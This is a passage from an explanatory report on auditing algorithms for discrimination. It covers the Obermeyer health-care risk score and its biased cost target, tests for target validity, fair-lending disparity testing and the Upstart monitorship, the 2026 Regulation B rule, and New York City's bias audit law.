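Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
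| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients it selected accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost, which is a drawback for a health system that wants to find its most expensive patients. But care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and does not reduce costs overall, so avoidable cost is a more sensible financial target than total cost. Using avoidable cost as the target also selected more Black patients. Either illness or avoidable cost looks like a good candidate for what the law calls a less discriminatory alternative, depending on what the health system says the programme is for.

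The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the model predict an index that combined cost and health instead of future cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not change the model's inputs or add a fairness constraint.

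Changing the inputs can also help when no better target is available. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. They trained one model to predict cost from everything available, and another to predict it without past costs or demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. They removed both kinds of input together, so the comparison does not show how much each mattered.

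They also derived a rule for when to leave an input out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, X the inputs already in the model and Z a further input. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with Y and Y′ in opposite directions. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves the prediction of Y, even though it usually worsens the prediction of Y′.

For example, suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. The person in that area is more likely to be arrested again but may well have committed fewer crimes, since heavy policing turns more crimes into arrests. Adding the neighbourhood to the model then improves its prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime. Y is usually unobserved, so a developer has to assume how it relates to Z. A useful blocklist here requires a theory of how the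 target is distorted, which a list of protected characteristics does not provide.

### Biased outcomes elsewhere

A fairness test inherits any bias in the outcome it treats as true, whether that outcome is an arrest, as with COMPAS, or a manager's rating. If managers rate women half a point below equally good men, a hiring model that exactly reproduces those ratings will pass its tests and still mark women down by half a point. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives an example from lending. A test might check whether disabled and non-disabled people who repaid earlier loans are equally likely to get a new one. That test would leave out a disabled person who failed to repay because employers had refused to hire her.

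A demographic parity test would have been misleading at the hospital, even though it uses no outcome and so cannot be distorted by a biased target. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. The algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients' records and 2.8% of white patients', an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients.

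The Black patients at this hospital were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so a fair algorithm would have selected more of them. The simulated correction would have moved the impact ratio further from parity, to about 0.16. An auditor cannot tell from selection rates alone whether a difference between groups is too large or too small for their difference in need. That requires a measure of need that the algorithm's target has not distorted.

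### Testing for an impermissible outcome

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposed a test in January 2026 for cases where nobody can observe the true outcome. "Discriminant validity" is a term from psychological testing. It means that a measure does not capture something it was not supposed to measure, as when a questionnaire for depression mostly detects chronic pain. Coston's test asks whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than an impermissible one, such as race. With several acceptable outcomes, it works like this:

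1. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, using data set aside for this purpose, so that the score becomes a probability of that outcome.
2. For each person, calculate how wrong the probability was for each outcome, and rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
3. Average the rank of the impermissible outcome over everyone. With three acceptable outcomes and one impermissible one, the average would be 2.5 if the model predicted them all equally well.
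4. Shuffle the outcomes' errors within each person many times to see how often chance alone produces an average rank as high as the real one. If it rarely does, the model passes.

Passing the test is evidence that the model does not mainly predict the impermissible outcome, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

The main example is a model that uses law-school applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

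The failures on race are less informative than they look, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After recalibration, a score that contained no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and about a 50% chance of above-median grades. Coston's main measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. The error on race would be 0.07 for every white person, and the error on first-year grades would be 0.69 for everyone. Race would rank first or second for 93% of people, so the useless score would fail. Coston recalibrates to prevent differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but in this example recalibration seems to reintroduce that distortion.

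AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, does support the concern about the first model. The model's AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. The case against the second model is much weaker, because its scores' correlation with race was only 0.10, lower than with any of the acceptable outcomes.

Coston also applied the method to COMPAS. The test could not establish that the scores predicted rearrest better than they predicted being under 25, and the result for race fell just short of a pass. Coston stresses that even a pass would not show that rearrest is a good measure of crime.

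The same limitation would have mattered at the hospital. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th, so an auditor could have inferred little about a patient's race from the score. To expose the problem, the auditor would have had to name cost as the impermissible outcome and illness as the acceptable one, which would have required already recognizing the main flaw.

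### Audits of target variables since 2019

Some of the same researchers later published *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health-care organisations (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). They report from their work with dozens of organisations that a wrong target is far more common than a right target that the model predicts badly for one group. They advise an organisation to list its algorithms, write down what each one should ideally predict and what it actually predicts, and then test its scores against the ideal target. If an algorithm fails, the organisation should retrain it or stop using it. They say that no basic automated check can reveal a wrong target, so a person has to define the ideal one.

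Others have since built this question into more formal reviews. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022), written for models that predict hospital readmission, includes a check of whether the target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose comparing scores with an independent measure of clinical need before a hospital starts using a model, though they treat the result as diagnostic rather than as a pass or fail. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing the least biased of several candidate targets and reports a test on data from only 1,024 patients. A method that can be used with so little data could help a small hospital, but somebody still has to propose a better target and collect the data for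 it.

An audit against a better target should also check more than the overall average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the synthetic data to convert the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions. It predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, compared with the 1.36 that patients had. But it predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest third and too many for everyone else. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest third, and within that group the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. A model trained to predict illness had no detectable racial gap within any group of similar patients, though a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained.

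US regulation now covers these tools. A federal rule of May 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) forbids health-care providers to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The health department confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest remains in force.

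Analysts have begun to ask language models to build risk models, which can leave the choice of target to the software. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 language models on tasks that included care management. Patients who received extra care may have stayed healthier because of it, so a risk model trained on everyone's outcomes can underestimate how ill similar patients would become without help. One solution is to train only on patients who did not get the extra care. Without a hint, the six older language models never used this or an equivalent solution in the health-care task, and the five newer ones did so in 2% of their responses. In another 40% of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Nearly all of the newer models' responses were correct once the prompt explained how past decisions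 had affected the outcomes. The experiment did not test whether the models would flag a biased target such as cost.

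## Variable lists and disparity tests at US lenders

A credit model usually predicts whether an applicant will repay. That is closer to what a lender wants to know than medical spending was to illness. US lenders have also checked such models for discrimination for decades. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit. Until 2026, federal regulators interpreted both laws as forbidding unjustified disparate impact as well as disparate treatment.

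*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders carry out these checks. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the laws described a team responsible for fair lending. Participants mostly attributed this to bank examinations rather than lawsuits. The EEOC almost always waits for a complaint, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other financial regulators can inspect a lender's practices without suspecting a violation. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The sample includes nobody from smaller lenders, and some participants may have described their employers too favorably.

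### From risk rating to variable list

Suppose a bank builds a model to approve or reject personal loan applications. The bank first rates the model's risk, based largely on how directly the model affects consumers. The loan model gets the bank's most thorough review, whereas a model that forecasts call-centre staffing might get a light one.

Reviewers then check the model's input variables for protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. In the personal-loan model, marital status would be red, postcode might be yellow, and missed payments would be green.

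Reviewers then run a statistical check for permitted variables that correlate highly with a protected characteristic. Variables that each pass this check can still reveal group membership in combination, as they did in Facebook's lookalike tool.

The most familiar variables can get the least scrutiny. One lawyer's bank often ran no disparity tests on models that used ordinary credit records and application data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. An engineer said a lender might defend its use of credit scores by arguing that although Black applicants have lower scores on average, lenders have also observed more defaults among Black borrowers. That may be a good business justification, but it doesn't rule out another model that would do the job with a smaller disparity.

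### Measuring the disparity

Models with the highest risk ratings go on to a disparity test. Suppose the bank's model approves 50% of 1,000 white applicants and 44% of 1,000 Black applicants in this test. The impact ratio is 0.88 (44% divided by 50%). The gap between the approval rates is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

With enough applicants, almost any gap in approval rates is statistically significant, so large lenders also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. For example, with 100,000 people in each group, approval rates of 50% and 49.5% differ by more than two standard errors, although the impact ratio is 0.99. Black and colleagues found no agreed threshold for a gap that matters in practice. The personal-loan model would pass under the four-fifths rule but fail under the 0.90 threshold used by the outside monitor of the lender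 Upstart.

An impact ratio works only for yes-or-no decisions. For interest rates and credit limits, lenders use the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (protected group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation across all applicants

If the bank offers Black applicants an average interest rate of 17.2% and white applicants 16%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the SMD is 0.24. Upstart's monitor treated only values above 0.30 as practically significant, so this gap would pass. It would still cost the average Black borrower an extra $120 a year for every $10,000 owed. A lender whose rates vary more can pass with a larger gap, because the SMD is the gap divided by the standard deviation.

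One lawyer's bank instead compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If the model did not widen the existing difference between groups, the bank considered the model low risk. This resembles a calibration test, but the evidence is incomplete because a lender observes defaults only among people who got loans.

Comparing approval rates and prices can also miss a model that predicts badly for one group. If a bank approved half of its white applicants by careful assessment and half of its Black applicants by tossing a coin, the impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but many creditworthy Black applicants would be rejected while others who will default were approved. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) argues that regulators have neglected this kind of disparity. Credit scores show a milder version of it, because the correlation between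 score and later default differs between minority and non-minority applicants.

Lenders leave many protected groups untested. An engineer told Black and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex, although ECOA also covers religion, national origin, age, marital status and income from public assistance, among other characteristics. Firms were "not very interested" in covering more groups because they believed regulators were satisfied. Data on disability are especially hard to get. Upstart's monitor tested for race, sex and age, but left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants because it could not identify them reliably enough.

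### Estimating race from a surname and an address

In the personal-loan example, the bank knew each applicant's race. Mortgage lenders ask for it, though applicants may decline to answer. For most other loans, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, generally bars lenders from asking unless they want to test their own compliance. Few lenders use this exception. In a 2014 paper, the CFPB signalled that lenders could estimate race instead, and Black and colleagues think this gave lenders a reason to avoid collecting the real data.

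The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Meta also uses. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ Σ [P(race | surname) × P(area | race)]

The denominator sums over all racial groups so that the probabilities add up to 1. P(area | race) is the share of a group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area. Both inputs come from census data.

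Suppose 30% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying each surname share by the relative likelihood of living there gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.7), or about 63%, up from 30% based on the surname alone.

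If a bank has estimated a 63% probability that an applicant is Black, it can count her as Black because the estimate is above 50%, leave her out because the estimate is below a stricter cutoff such as 80%, or count her as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one. These choices can produce different impact ratios from the same applications.

Errors in the estimates often make a disparity look smaller. Take the bank's true approval rates of 44% and 50%. Suppose that 20% of the people it classes as Black are white, that 5% of those it classes as white are Black, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with creditworthiness. The measured approval rates are then:

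- Classed as Black: 0.80 × 44% + 0.20 × 50% = 45.2%
- Classed as white: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 44% = 49.7%

The measured impact ratio is 0.91 instead of 0.88, so the model passes a threshold of 0.90 that it should have failed.

But the mistakes are probably related to creditworthiness, because the method relies on where people live. Suppose 800 Black and 200 white applicants live in a poor district, and 200 Black and 800 white in a richer one. The bank approves 40% of applicants in the first and 60% in the second, whatever their race. The true approval rates are 44% for Black applicants and 56% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.79. If the method classed everyone in the poor district as Black and everyone in the richer one as white, the measured ratio would be 0.67. The misclassified Black applicants are those with the best chance of approval, so leaving them out of the Black group exaggerates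 the gap.

Real estimates are more accurate than this because they use surnames, but a lender cannot tell from the estimates alone whether they understate or overstate the disparity. A bank that also offers mortgages could compare estimated with self-reported race for its mortgage applicants, although they may differ from people who want personal loans.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

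If the bank finds a significant disparity, its next task is to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants in the interview study relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the bank removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the disparity and accuracy, then puts the variable back and tries the next.

Drop-one analysis, which removes one variable at a time, can work for a short scorecard but works badly when variables overlap. If a model uses both the age of the oldest account and the average age of all accounts, removing either one changes little, because the model relies more on the other. Removing both might reduce the disparity, but drop-one analysis doesn't test that. A model with 50 variables has about a quadrillion possible combinations of inputs, and drop-one analysis tests only 50 of them. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works.

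A few lenders search much more widely by training thousands of candidate models with different inputs and hyperparameters (training settings, such as how many layers a decision tree may have). They then pick the model with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. Others use adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the first one's results for disparities and provides feedback that helps reduce them. An engineer who had used it found it far more effective than drop-one analysis.

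Even a good search achieves little if the lender accepts no loss of performance, which was the policy at several firms. Many lenders judge performance by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. A KS of 0.5 means that, at the best cutoff, the share of defaulters the model flags is 50 percentage points higher than the share of good borrowers it flags. One vendor described modellers who refused to switch from a model with a KS of 0.50 to one with 0.49. The same vendor said lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that accepts that loss when the economy changes needs a good reason to reject the same loss when it would reduce a disparity.

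Participants also blamed how lenders organise the work. The people who build a model usually have no access to race data, which only a separate testing team can see. At some firms the builders couldn't see the test results either, so they knew they had to change the model but not how. One bank gave its builders a tool that estimates the disparity without revealing anyone's race. The bank limited the number of runs, because a builder could infer the demographic data from the results of 150 runs.

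A rejected applicant who sues is in a much weaker position, because the person alleging discrimination usually has to show that an alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less demanding way to do this. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the company's data and plots each model's error against the gap in its selection rates. A formula then predicts the best combinations of error and gap that a model as large as the disputed one could achieve. If the disputed model is far from those combinations, better alternatives probably exist. The plaintiff would still need the company to provide some data and disclose the model's approximate size. So far, the researchers have tried the method only on synthetic data.

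### The monitoring of Upstart

Fair-lending reviews are normally confidential, but the online lending platform Upstart let outsiders publish their review of its lending. Upstart's model approves and prices consumer loans for partner banks, using education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that using education data in lending could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

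Before testing began, Upstart changed its education variables to group colleges by graduates' average income instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for those institutions, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

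Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports the monitor's variable checks and disparity tests. The monitor found no variable that was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It defined a close proxy narrowly, as a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. Some variables were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that they helped predict repayment mainly for that reason. Upstart nevertheless agreed to truncate more of the variables that could reveal age, for example by treating every credit history longer than a set number of years as the same length. The monitor tested variables individually and acknowledged that combinations formed inside the model could still act as proxies.

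Approval disparities were a larger problem for Upstart. The impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90, and no gap in interest rates exceeded an SMD of 0.30. Unlike New York's regulator in the Apple Card investigation, the monitor deliberately did not adjust for credit factors, because even a legitimate factor may have a less discriminatory substitute. It also said that disparities of this size are common in credit models. Upstart called them "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

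The monitor then searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of variables and hyperparameters. A model qualified only if it did not perform meaningfully worse than the original, create a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or become meaningfully less accurate for another group. The monitor found a model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants, though it didn't check whether the model was meaningfully less accurate for other groups. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the method to future versions instead of adopting that alternative.

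### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on what "meaningfully worse" meant. Both measured models' prediction error by cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides past loans into five parts, trains the model on four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing.

These invented figures show how the same results can lead to opposite conclusions:

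| Part used as the test | Original model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 483 | 3 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 504 | 4 |

The monitor looked at how much the original model's error varies. In this example, the standard error of the average error is about 7 points, so an average between 493 and 507 would be unsurprising. The alternative's 504 falls within that range, so the monitor would accept it. For Upstart's real model, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points and used that as its tolerance.

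Upstart instead compared the two models on each part. The alternative was worse every time, by almost the same amount, and the average difference was more than 12 times its standard error, so Upstart would reject the alternative.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate. Some groups of loans are harder to predict than others, and comparing the models on the same loans removes that source of noise. But it doesn't show whether 4 points matter to the business, because with enough data, a difference too small to affect profits can be statistically significant.

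The monitor's range isn't a good measure of the cost of a less accurate model either, because the range narrows as the lender runs more tests, which doesn't change the cost. The monitor estimated that 15 test results instead of five would shrink the tolerance from 10 points to about 5.

A more practical comparison tested the models on later loans. The monitor trained an original model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the original's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test covered a single quarter and a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the monitor had used data up to 2021 to choose which variables to remove.

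Upstart typically wanted an improvement of at least 1 point to justify the expense of replacing a model. By that standard, a loss of 8.9 points would be serious, but a loss of 0.4 points probably would not. The monitor also found that a possible alternative predicted default practically as well as the original model. The two differed when the measure also included early repayment, which reduces the interest that investors receive. Upstart argued that it had less room to compromise than a bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy.

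Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse on this point. Upstart adopted nearly everything else, including a search for alternatives whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. It considered adversarial debiasing more effective but, citing operational costs, planned to use it mainly when the ratio was below 0.80. The monitor did not verify how well Upstart's new methods worked.

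The monitor warned that a lender which insists on equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative model. That seems right, because the lender has already optimised the original for the metric used to compare them. A lender could avoid much of the argument by deciding, before it sees any alternatives, how large a drop in performance it will accept, and by using the same tolerance it applies to ordinary declines.

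### Whether the correction is itself discrimination

Many lenders avoid the stronger methods because they use data on race at some point during development. Lenders fear that this legally counts as disparate treatment, even when the purpose is to reduce a disparity. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can directly factor demographics into building a model.

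The obvious precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that New Haven committed disparate treatment when it discarded its firefighters' exam results because of the racial gap in pass rates. An employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap alone did not meet that standard. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job related or that the city had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative, and it had evidence of neither.

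On a strict reading, a lender that replaces a model because the new one approves more Black applicants has done what New Haven did. The lender has accepted, with race in mind, that some people the old model would have approved will now be rejected. An impact ratio of 0.88 would not justify the change.

A more permissive reading relies on another part of the opinion. The Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's firefighters had studied for and taken an exam whose rules the city had already set. Loan applicants have no comparable claim to one version of a credit model, which the lender may soon replace. If the lender uses race only to compare finished candidate models, and no model takes race as an input, every applicant faces the same rule. An engineer in the interview study said that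 the firm's lawyers had approved this kind of search because it kept demographic data at arm's length. Black and colleagues also disagree with the industry's strict view, although they leave the legal argument to others.

The permissive reading is more convincing when a lender chooses between race-blind models before using either. It offers less protection to adversarial debiasing, because that method uses data on race to train the model, and none to separate cutoffs by race. *Ricci* was also an employment case, so a court might apply it differently to credit.

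### The 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that ECOA has no "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate-impact liability. The old regulation had recognised the test since 1977. Under its official commentary, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business purpose and a less discriminatory method would not have served that purpose about as well.

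The agency's main reason is the wording of the statute. The agency says that ECOA does not mention disparate-impact claims or contain the language about effects that supports them under other laws, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and the agency concludes that this phrase does not refer to effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). It gives more weight to matching the statute than to the interests of people who had relied on the old interpretation. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

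Opponents sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to Ballard Spahr's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), they argue that the Supreme Court used the same phrase, "on the basis of", when it recognised disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that Congress modelled ECOA on that decision. They add that Congress removed draft language that would have pointed only to intentional discrimination, and later twice declined to narrow the law in that way. They also challenge the agency's procedure, including a 32-day comment period, and the acting director's authority to lead the agency.

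The plaintiffs are two non-profits, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, and two companies that sell this kind of testing. One company, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitoring, and Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. Their business interest is a reason to treat their predictions of harm with some caution, though it doesn't make the legal argument wrong.

A second suit, brought by the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, followed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced it for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The plaintiffs challenge the same three parts of the rule as the first group: the end of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged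 groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day, and no ruling on the rule's validity has been reported.

Ballard Spahr expects that the federal trial and appeals courts in Washington would probably allow disparate-impact claims under ECOA if they reached the question, but that such claims would face serious difficulty at the Supreme Court, which has never decided the question. The plaintiffs could also win on procedure alone, which would send the rule back to the agency without settling what the statute means.

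### Duties that remain

Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally. Under the new commentary, this includes using neutral criteria as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on a protected basis. The red and yellow lists therefore keep their legal purpose. The word "advantaging" creates a risk for lenders that try to reduce disparities, because a rejected white applicant could argue that the lender chose its variables to favour Black applicants.

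The rule also weakens a lender's defence for correcting a disparity under the strict reading of *Ricci*, which allows the correction only when the lender has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The CFPB now says that ECOA does not create that liability for personal loans, so the lender would need to point to another law that does.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumers' lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center. The center is also counsel in the Massachusetts suit. State laws may cover personal loans, car loans and credit cards, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that New York law can reach disparate impact. A borrower can still bring such a claim under ECOA, but would have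 to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Lenders must still keep records and notify applicants when they refuse credit.

The larger change may be in what examiners ask for. Even before the rule, the CFPB said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. Participants in the interview study said that examinations were the main reason their firms searched for less discriminatory models. A bank that makes only personal loans, in a state without its own disparate-impact law, now faces little outside pressure to run the disparity test and no pressure from the CFPB to act on the result.

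## New York City's bias audit law and the Workday lawsuit

US lenders test for disparities mostly because an examiner might ask about them, and they keep the results confidential. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, instead requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the impact ratios from bias audits of those tools. Earlier that year, a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, sued Workday, whose recruiting software thousands of employers use. His lawsuit concerns the same kind of tool, but much of it depends on questions that can't be answered from the published ratios.

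### What an audit must report

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define "substantially" narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply and doesn't have to tell anyone.

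An employer needs an independent audit less than a year old before using a covered tool. The auditor compares women with men, seven racial and ethnic categories with one another, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, such as Asian women, with one another. If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor reports the usual impact ratio, based on selection rates.

Many tools produce scores instead. For these, the auditor finds the median score of everyone the tool assessed. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who scored above that median:

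impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The employer must post the rates and ratios on its website, along with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

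The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and may keep using the tool. However, potential plaintiffs could use the published ratio as evidence.

A good ratio for a scored tool can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if 80 men and 20 women have the top 100 scores, and the employer interviews only those 100 people, the selection rates are 8% and 2%, a ratio of 0.25. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the ratio depends on the cutoff whenever groups' scores have different distributions. They add that an employer might use no cutoff and instead interview applicants in ranked order until it makes an offer.

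### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The law sets no pass mark, so readers of an audit tend to judge it against 0.8. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace that number to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for it, only an account of the drafting meeting. According to that account, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a proper statistical test, but they knew the state's staff couldn't run one, so they settled for a ratio that anyone could calculate.

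Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. Under the guidelines, the agencies would generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then had to show that its test was valid, which usually meant an expensive study of whether the test predicted job performance. An employer could avoid the cost of a study by keeping its ratio above 0.8, even if its test measured nothing useful.

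The guidelines list exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Recruitment can also affect the ratio. An employer that makes a special effort to attract women may receive more applications from women who don't meet its requirements, which lowers the ratio, while one with a reputation for rejecting women may receive applications from only the strongest women, which raises it.

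Computer scientists dropped these qualifications when they adopted the rule, turning a rough guide to which employers deserved a closer look into a definition of the legal wrong. Watkins and Chen quote *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Feldman and colleagues, which defines a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the minority's selection rate is no more than 0.8 times the majority's. Fairness software then spread this metric under the same name.

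The new definition also changed which group the others are compared with. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, while Feldman and colleagues always divide by the majority's rate. If a tool selects 60% of the minority and 30% of the majority, Feldman and colleagues' ratio is 2.0, so the software reports no disparate impact. Under the guidelines, the majority's rate is divided by the minority's, and the ratio is 0.5. The difference matters for hiring tools because several recent language models favoured women and Black applicants in name-swap tests.

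### Why 0.8 is not the legal test

Raghavan and Kim explain that courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Plaintiffs have won with ratios above 0.8 and lost with ratios below it, especially in small samples. Judges usually give more weight to statistical significance, and both measures are relevant only to the first of the three steps in a disparate-impact case.

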